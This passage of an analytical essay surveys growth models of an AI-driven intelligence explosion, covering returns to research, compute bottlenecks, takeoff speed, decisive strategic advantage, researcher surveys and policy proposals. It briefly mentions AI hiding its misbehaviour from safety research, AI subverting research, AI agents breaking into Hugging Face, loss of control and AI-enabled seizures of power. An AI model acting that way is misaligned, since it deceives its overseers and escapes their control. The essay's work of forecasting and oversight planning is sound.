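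After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − β). As before, growth accelerates only when r is above 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), measuring research effort by the number of people who publish in a field. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates for three subfields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 around the central estimate of 1.89 for language models. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.26 and the interval includes values well below 1. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess.

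Chan and colleagues turn Ho and Whitfill's results into a timetable. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as better software now takes to double training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

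This calculation assumes that AI already does all of the research, that r doesn't fall, and that no shortage of chips, data or time limits progress. It also requires software to become about 360 times as efficient.

The value of λ, 1.40, is a less obvious weakness. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of research, although duplicated effort should make it less than double. The condition for acceleration depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but the timetable depends on the difference between them. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly 2 years if λ is 1 and 3.7 years if λ is 0.5.

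Changing r has an even larger effect. With λ at 1, the ends of the interval for r in language models give 11 months and 7.6 years. The slower case would require software to become about two quadrillion times as efficient, and improvements would surely run out before then. But all of these figures start from today's pace and leave out the jump from suddenly adding millions of AI researchers, so the real transition could also be quicker.

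Thorstad's complaint that the argument relies on unsupported assumptions about growth applies most to r. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Chip research has become harder, yet Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending still led to about five doublings of operations per dollar.

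A better reason to doubt the estimates is that they come from years when training runs were growing quickly, and some improvements only help at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old language model designs with and without various innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, all but about 2.6-fold of that gain came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If researchers had worked with a fixed stock of chips, they might have made far less progress for the same effort, and r would be lower than the estimates suggest.

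The true r may also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better post-training and tools. The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible but is too weak to justify a date for an explosion.

### Do experiments need ever more chips?

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research effort as a combination of labour (L) and the chips that run experiments (K). In this model, whether limited computing prevents an explosion depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising company uses σ% more computing per researcher. A high σ means that researchers can easily replace experiments with careful thought.

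If labour and chips have equal weights, the formula is

research effort = (½K^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

At σ = 1, it becomes the square root of K × L. In the table, K stays at 1 and labour increases.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research effort with 1 unit of labour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With 100 units | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| With 10,000 units | 2 | 100 | 2,550 |
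| Condition for an explosion | β below 0 | r above 2 | r above 1 |

When σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles research effort. But S^β keeps growing as the software improves, so the growth rate falls unless β is negative, which would mean that improvements get easier to find over time. Human researchers could then produce an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

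At σ = 1, a hundred times as much labour gives only ten times as much effort, so the r needed for an explosion doubles to 2. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high. If σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, and the chips no longer affect the condition.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

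They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, no amount of thinking could make up for a missing experiment. The two results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

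Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing they spent on research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they spent on training. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it really was constant, but assuming a constant fraction forces the number of full-size experiments to stay constant too, and they acknowledge that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

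The dispute is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run 1,000 of them on the chips that one full-size test would need. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. However, a small test can miss an improvement that matters only at scale. For example, the transformer brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so a laboratory that tried it only on small models might have thought it barely worth adopting.

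AI could loosen this limit by getting better at predicting large results from small tests. The pessimistic calculation assumes that this skill never improves.

### Tasks that stay with people

Even with enough chips, research might be held up by tasks that still need people. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled output as the product of many tasks that machines take over one by one. If all the tasks are needed, growth eventually depends on those that improve most slowly, so the economists emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used a similar model in a 2026 paper subtitled *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

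Tadepalli objects that the usual growth models of AI research treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, extra copies of an AI can only do tasks that AI can already do.

A fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips share the research. AI can do some fraction a of the tasks, and people do the rest. Let X be the size of the AI workforce, measured so that the human workforce is 1. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and everyone works where they are most useful, research output is

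1 ÷ (a² ÷ X + (1 − a)²)

until AI can do so many tasks that its workforce is spread too thinly. After that point, people go back to helping with the automated tasks, and output is just 1 + X.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce equal to the human one | 100 times the human one | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 3.96 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 55 | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 101 | 10,000 |

In the top row, AI gets more efficient but learns no new tasks. Making the AI workforce 100 times as large barely doubles output, because people still have to do the other half of the work. In the left-hand column, even AI that can do nearly everything adds little, because there are chips for only a few copies.

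Tadepalli derives the conditions for an explosion by assuming that better technology raises efficiency and shrinks the unautomated share at constant proportional rates. Each kind of improvement then has its own version of r. When cumulative research doubles, efficiency returns are the number of times the AI workforce doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the limit in the right-hand column doubles. The slower kind of improvement eventually determines the rate of progress, so a software-driven intelligence explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

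In this model AI never does every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks it doesn't do shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. He uses METR's time horizon for a 50% success rate and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From METR's data on how long people need for various tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. After adjusting for growth in research staff and for how strongly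 tasks depend on one another, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Result | Share of draws |
| --- | --- |
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Efficiency improves too slowly | 37% |
| Capability improves too slowly | 7% |
| Both improve too slowly | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, much of which is old or noisy. The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

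The rate of efficiency progress accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. His estimate of this rate, 1.07, is a weighted average of sources that differ widely. It would rise to about 1.36 if he used only the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance, and fall to about 0.1 if he used only Gundlach and colleagues' figure for gains that don't depend on scale.

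The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. Its formula for long tasks relies on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had plenty of time and money but gave up on ideas too soon and misjudged their results. If AI lacks good judgement, a longer time horizon on well-defined tasks could greatly overstate the share of research it can do.

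The model also leaves out the chips used to run experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's objection applies in full. But it also leaves out a possible cause of an explosion, superhuman judgement, because AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as more efficient at that one task.

Bottleneck tasks are a better argument against endless acceleration than against a large temporary one. Suppose people must always do 5% of the tasks. With the same elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited AI workforce could still raise research output 400-fold. Even if extra work on one task could not make up for a lack of work on another, output could still rise 20-fold. Progress would then slow again as improvements became harder to find, but by that point advances that would otherwise have taken years might have been made in months.

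### Feedback through chips and revenue

A shortage of chips matters less if AI also helps to make chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) models how progress in one field speeds up research in others. Better chips let companies run more AI systems as researchers, which improve both software and chips, and the extra output funds more chips and research.

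Cunningham and colleagues use a square table of numbers to determine whether progress accelerates. Each number measures how strongly one thing that accumulates, such as software or chips, speeds up its own growth or that of another. Progress accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined strength of all these feedback loops, is above 1.

In a made-up example, a 1% improvement in software speeds up additions to software by 0.8% and additions to chips by 0.3%. A 1% improvement in chips speeds up additions to chips by 0.8% and additions to software by 0.3%.

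| | Effect on additions to software | Effect on additions to chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% better software | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1% better chips | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because a 1% improvement in either one speeds up additions to that field by only 0.8%. But if both improve by 1%, each also gets 0.3% from the other, so additions to each speed up by 1.1%. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is 1.1, which is above 1, so together the fields accelerate.

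An explosion may be possible even if software research alone can't drive one. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. There are no good data on which tasks those would be. The feedback loop through chips is much slower than the one through software because new factories take years to build. An acceleration could therefore meet the mathematical condition for an explosion and still take a decade to become dramatic.

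### Is today's feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues test the software loop against current figures. The loop is self-sustaining if the product of three quantities is above 1:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If any one effect is very small, the loop fails however large the others are.

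They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for AI to sustain an acceleration by itself. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at 9% a point, compared with about 4 times at 15%. So AI can be very useful to researchers and still fall short of the threshold.

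METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast doesn't contradict this. The condition is about what would happen if the supply of chips and staff stopped growing, and at Anthropic both have kept growing.

Both numbers are rough. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. No public figures exist for spending on running AI researchers.

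Crossing the threshold once would not guarantee an explosion either. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI improves only some parts of the software. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that step's computing to almost nothing cuts the total by almost half, and then the gains stop. Some steps also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most become twice as fast.

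### Exponential growth or a vertical asymptote

Some of these models predict that progress becomes infinite on a particular date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University worked out which kinds of feedback would really do this. He starts with a common equation:

rate of change of A = k × A^m

A is some measure of AI capability and k is a constant. In terms of the earlier equation for software, m = 1 + λ − β, so m is greater than 1 whenever r is greater than 1.

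A grows in proportion to the square of time if m is ½, and exponentially if m is 1. If m is above 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, when m is 2 and both A and k start at 1, A equals 1 ÷ (1 − t). It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and grows without limit as t approaches 1.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord shows that the equation excludes this possibility only because it uses powers of A. If the rate of change is A × log(A), growth is doubly exponential, which means that the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. A then outgrows every ordinary exponential but stays finite at all times. This could happen if each researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

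For any other formula, the curve has a vertical asymptote if the times that A would spend at each level on its way to infinity add up to a finite total. The time spent at a level is inversely proportional to A's speed there.

Ord's more important argument is about what he calls the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. In the equations above, every tiny improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and deploy a better system before it can contribute.

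Suppose A starts at 2 and each round of research adds A² to it. If improvements took effect continuously, A would reach infinity halfway through the first round. If they take effect at the end of each round, A goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. A is finite after every round, and as long as each round takes at least some minimum time, A is finite on every date.

A can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. If the rounds last half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into one year, and A becomes infinite even if each round adds only 1. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time has no limit, and A stays finite on every date however much each round adds. So whether A has an asymptote depends mainly on how quickly the rounds get shorter.

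Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this soon stops helping if the model stays the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. In one course he thinks likely, automation shortens the generations for a while, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a very fast exponential, then levels off as AI nears some limit.

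Generation time is also a problem for the timetable from Chan and colleagues. At ten times the current rate of progress, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months. The forecast works only if most improvements don't require a new training run. Repeatedly improving the same model through post-training could help, though nobody knows how far that can go.

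None of this makes an explosion in the ordinary sense unlikely. Modellers generally don't expect capability to become infinite, and Ord says even a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers. His analysis mostly weakens attempts to predict the future from current measurements. Whether a curve eventually becomes vertical depends on its whole future path, so results like Tadepalli's 1.07 or Cunningham and colleagues' 9% are evidence about the direction of the trend but can't settle whether it will.

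### What remains of the three assumptions

The models measure AI's contribution in copies, research effort or tasks. A thousand specialised programs could supply any of these, so the models don't require a single self-improving system. Like Davidson's model, though, they usually assume that everyone can use each improvement as soon as it is made.

Growth models can also easily drop the assumption that takeoff begins only after human level. Some calculations start with AI that can fully replace human researchers because this simplifies the algebra. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues let partial automation speed up research, and an explosion is still possible in their models.

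The single-quantity assumption is harder to remove. In the equation for r, a single number, software efficiency, stands for everything that makes AI better at research. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to weigh cheaper AI against more capable AI in such a number. For their calculation, they make the questionable assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to software quality, whether the AI becomes cheaper or more capable.

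Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, but makes both depend on one level of technology and ranks every task by its length. The model therefore can't represent an AI that could finish a month of programming but couldn't judge a one-hour experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues go furthest, in an extension that separates the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for software progress to accelerate. AI could therefore improve explosively at optimising AI while progress in its other abilities did not accelerate, perhaps for lack of data. But they return to a single index when they compare the model with real figures.

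The single index does more harm for some questions than for others. The choice of scale affects whether progress looks exponential, but Ord points out that it often doesn't change the date of a vertical asymptote. For example, a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same time.

That is not true of every pair of measures. If AI's average time between mistakes became infinite, its reliability would only reach 100%. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would mean perfect performance on tasks of that kind, but the system might still be unable to learn from experience or think of an original research question.

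Models that don't assume a single system or a human-level threshold can still produce an explosion. Whether they do depends mostly on the returns to research, the need for experiments and the speed of automation. All the models here still rely at least partly on a single measure of progress.

| Model | One scale of ability? | One self-improving system? | Feedback only from human level? | Does it produce an explosion? |
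| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson (2023) | Mostly: AI learns tasks in a fixed order | No | No | Usually a rapid acceleration; median of about 3 years from 20% to full automation |
| Whitfill and Wu | Yes: quality of algorithms | No: many copies | Starts there for simplicity | Possible if thought can replace experiments; very unlikely if it can't |
| Chan and colleagues, using Ho and Whitfill's r | Yes: software quality | No: many copies | Starts there for simplicity | Yes if r stays above 1; ten times today's pace after about 1.5 years |
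| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek | Partly: separate measures for software and hardware | No | No | Yes if the combined loops are strong enough |
| Ord | Yes, but the date of an asymptote is the same on many scales | No | No | Growth can be faster than exponential; infinite only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes in the calibration; one extension separates narrow from broad abilities | No | No | Not self-sustaining at present, but getting closer |
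| Tadepalli | Partly: separates efficiency from capability, but both follow one level of technology | No | No: AI never does every task | In 49% of draws |

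## Consequences for the speed, order and spread of takeoff

An intelligence explosion without the three assumptions would differ from the one in Bostrom's graph. AI would surpass people at some things years before others, several companies or countries might go through takeoff at once, and research would speed up well before AI could do all of it. These differences affect which dangers come first, who has the most power and how much time everyone else has to respond.

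### Which abilities arrive first

If AI's abilities improve unevenly, AI would become superhuman at hacking, biology and military command at different times. Chan and colleagues think it could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cyber security and mathematics long before it surpasses people generally. One reason is that computers can quickly check answers in mathematics and coding.

This order could give people some warning. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI still depended on people to direct its research. Governments that respond to such incidents would have some time to prepare for more general systems.

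But an early ability can also be dangerous if it arrives before the defences are ready. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack. The software company needs 10 days to write a fix and hospitals need another 15 to install it, so the hospitals are protected five days before the attack is ready. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the attack takes 3 days and the fix takes 1, but installation still takes 15. Attackers now have 13 days to strike, even though AI sped up both sides' programming equally.

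Chan and colleagues expect defence to be able to keep pace with attack in cyber security, because both are largely digital, though they accept that slow organisations could hold defenders back. They are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Making a virus also takes laboratory work, so faster design doesn't remove every obstacle for an attacker, but after a release nearly all the slow work falls on the defenders.

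The order in which abilities are automated could also favour defence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give the example of AI that forecasts when and how attackers might strike. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons development, defenders will be better prepared at any given level of danger. They also warn that safety research may speed up less than other AI research, because improvements in safety are hard to measure, especially if AI hides its misbehaviour. This fits the experiments with research agents, which did best when a program could score their work.

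### Could one project dominate?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one project to achieve complete world domination. He compares the length of takeoff with the gap between projects. If takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader will have superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts decades, many projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible. Bostrom also thought that an AI project might keep its lead more easily than a large human organisation, whose members leak secrets and pursue their own goals.

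Today's leading developers are close together and learn from one another, which makes it less certain that any one of them would dominate. The usual reply is that the same lag in months becomes a much bigger lead when progress accelerates. For example, a follower might copy everything the leader does exactly three months later. Under the timetable from Chan and colleagues, the leader's software would be about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's at the original pace, but about 14 times as efficient after 17 months of acceleration.

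But that lead is temporary. Software improvements must eventually run into limits, and once the leader's progress slows, the follower will reach the same level three months later. To gain lasting control, the leader has to do something decisive before the follower catches up.

Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* claims that superintelligence would probably provide a decisive military advantage. Chan and colleagues say more cautiously that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But winning in cyberspace wouldn't necessarily disable a rival's nuclear submarines, so it might fall well short of the advantage Bostrom had in mind. Such a lead could still be very dangerous, because rivals who expect to lose might threaten or attack first. Having several competitors could therefore make world domination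 less likely and war more likely.

The number of systems also matters less than who controls them. A million AI workers that all obey one company's executives could concentrate power as much as a single superintelligence. Chan and colleagues mention that, inside a country, people with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers, and that a government that automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate in a seizure of power.

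Who gains power also depends on how much of the economy takes part in the feedback loop. In 2025, Forethought distinguished three types of intelligence explosion.

| Type | What AI improves | Who could hold power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | By default, one company or country |
| Chip technology | Software and the design of chips | Also the companies and countries that design and make advanced chips |
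| Full industrial | Software, chip design and the production of chips | Many countries and industries, including suppliers of factories, materials and energy |

Forethought expects explosions that involve hardware to start more gradually than a software explosion, though they could become very fast later. A country with no leading AI developer would have more bargaining power in a full industrial explosion, because others would need its minerals, electricity or factories. But one type of explosion could lead to another, so a company that had won a software explosion might enter the industrial stage far ahead of everyone else.

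### A gradual start and a fast finish

If AI speeds up research before it matches people, the start of takeoff should be visible, but the end can still be abrupt because even steady automation can leave most of the acceleration until then. Suppose AI takes over another 10% of research tasks each year and does just enough work on them to keep up with the people doing the rest. Under the formula in Davidson's model, the first five years would produce about seven years' worth of progress at the old pace. The 11 months in which AI's share of tasks rose from 90% to 99% would produce about 23 years' worth. The real contrast would be smaller because improvements get harder to find and experiments take time.

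A slow takeoff therefore isn't necessarily a safe one, and in Davidson's model it usually also means AGI arrives sooner. Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow enough to show up in several years of economic growth, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

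### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers agree more about the gradual start than about what follows. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously, nine were in academia, and the rest were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

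Seventeen interview participants described AI gradually changing from a coding assistant into a system that can do research by itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Fifteen participants distinguished having and judging ideas from running experiments, and often expected the first to be harder to automate.

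Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. More sceptical participants said that the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Both explanations are plausible. The 25 participants were volunteers, and Field and colleagues found many of them through their work on the subject or through personal contacts, so the sample can't show how common either view is.

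For AI Impacts, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked roughly 300 of them whether this argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was "about even", meaning a 41–60% chance, as it had been in 2016 and 2022.

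Individual answers varied widely around that median. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of respondents to the 2016 survey thought the argument was likely or quite likely correct, while 50% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median chance of 20% to explosive technological progress within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and 80% within 30 years. They evidently expected a large acceleration eventually, but probably not a sudden one.

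The survey question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so the answers don't show what respondents expected from AI that does a quarter or half of it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in AI Impacts' next survey, from December 2024, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would surpass people at every task by 2042, five years earlier than the 2023 survey's estimate. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

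In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be able to improve itself with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said it already could, 21% expected this within two years, 35% expected it to take between 3 and 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. The researchers probably disagree about whether this has already happened because they define it differently. Some may count AI that writes most of its successor's code, while others may also require it to choose the research.

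### Which signs would appear first

The public may not see the most capable research systems. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such systems for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected more internal use. By keeping the systems internal, companies would avoid helping competitors and could spend scarce computing power on their own research. The need for revenue is the main pressure to release them.

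Much of the evidence will therefore have to come from the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. The table groups some of these measures roughly in the order they might show a change.

| Sign | How to detect it | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can do more research tasks | Tests that compare AI, people and mixed teams | Most tests cover software engineering, and ability isn't the same as use |
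| AI takes over work inside a company | Records of researchers' time; lists of what AI may do without approval | Time tracking raises privacy concerns |
| Computing replaces staff | Computing's share of research spending; how much of it runs AI for internal work | Larger training runs can also raise spending |
| AI progress speeds up | The yearly fall in the computing needed for a given test score | The acceleration has already begun |
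| People lose track of the research | Mistakes that escape review; attempts by AI to subvert the work | Some of the harm has already happened |

Tests of longer research projects might be the most useful early sign. In a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%.

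The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they imagined AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, while the experts' figure barely changed. Neither group thought success at day-long tasks would be very informative, partly because many already expected it by 2027. Because there were so few participants, these results are only weak evidence about what would persuade people in general.

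A measure is also of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the company hasn't proposed levels at which its published figures on productivity, automation and oversight would trigger limits.

Choosing thresholds is difficult. A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues pointed out that the more precisely you define a red line, such as a particular test score, the further it gets from the danger you care about. Interviewees were divided over red lines, but almost all favoured greater transparency.

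### Policies to prepare in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion starts, because it would outpace normal policymaking. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard figures on automation, and having independent evaluators test AI before companies use it internally. Auditors could also work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at nuclear power plants. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this kind of work, but the redactions suggest that the public might see little of the evidence.

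Their more restrictive options include limits on how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period, powers to pause particular research in data centres, and isolated networks for some tests. A limit on capabilities would need a measure of capability, so the problem of treating intelligence as a single quantity has practical consequences here. A cap on an average score could allow a dangerous jump in biology if progress elsewhere was slow. Separate limits for dangerous fields and for AI research would avoid this. A rule that applied only to individual models could similarly miss capabilities that agents have only when they work together.

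Other proposals are meant to influence which technologies advance first. Governments could use prizes, tax incentives or computing power to encourage work on safety and neglected diseases, and could pay for medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries reduce the risk of war by sharing information about incidents, simulating an intelligence explosion in war games, and developing ways to verify agreements that slow AI progress.

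They acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favourite. Delays would also postpone benefits such as new medicines. Reporting requirements seem worth introducing first, since they cost less and would help show whether the stricter measures are necessary.

### The case for slow, ordinary diffusion

Some people doubt that any of this preparation is urgent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 and noted that some observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that inventing a technology, turning it into products and getting organisations to use it are separate steps, and that the later steps have their own limits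 on speed. For example, factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to reorganise their buildings and their work to suit it.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects more directly that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good proposed the idea, and that people had made every major architectural breakthrough of 2023–2025. This is a fair warning against treating a theoretical possibility as a fact. But AI did very little AI research for nearly all of those sixty years, so the absence of an explosion is weak evidence about what will happen when AI does most of the research. Anthropic's recent acceleration is more relevant evidence.

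*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even the effects on other technologies could be fast. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies to this argument, and Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology if experiments, supply chains and regulation remain slow.

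The forecasters in METR's pilot disagreed even more about these effects than about AI progress. The pilot asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they imagined a threefold acceleration in AI, but the gap didn't close, because the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such extreme results.

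The diffusion argument is weaker for research inside AI companies than for the rest of the economy, a difference Davidson already allowed for in his forecasts. The argument also offers limited reassurance about misuse, because a hospital that takes years to adopt AI could still be attacked by someone who adopted it immediately.
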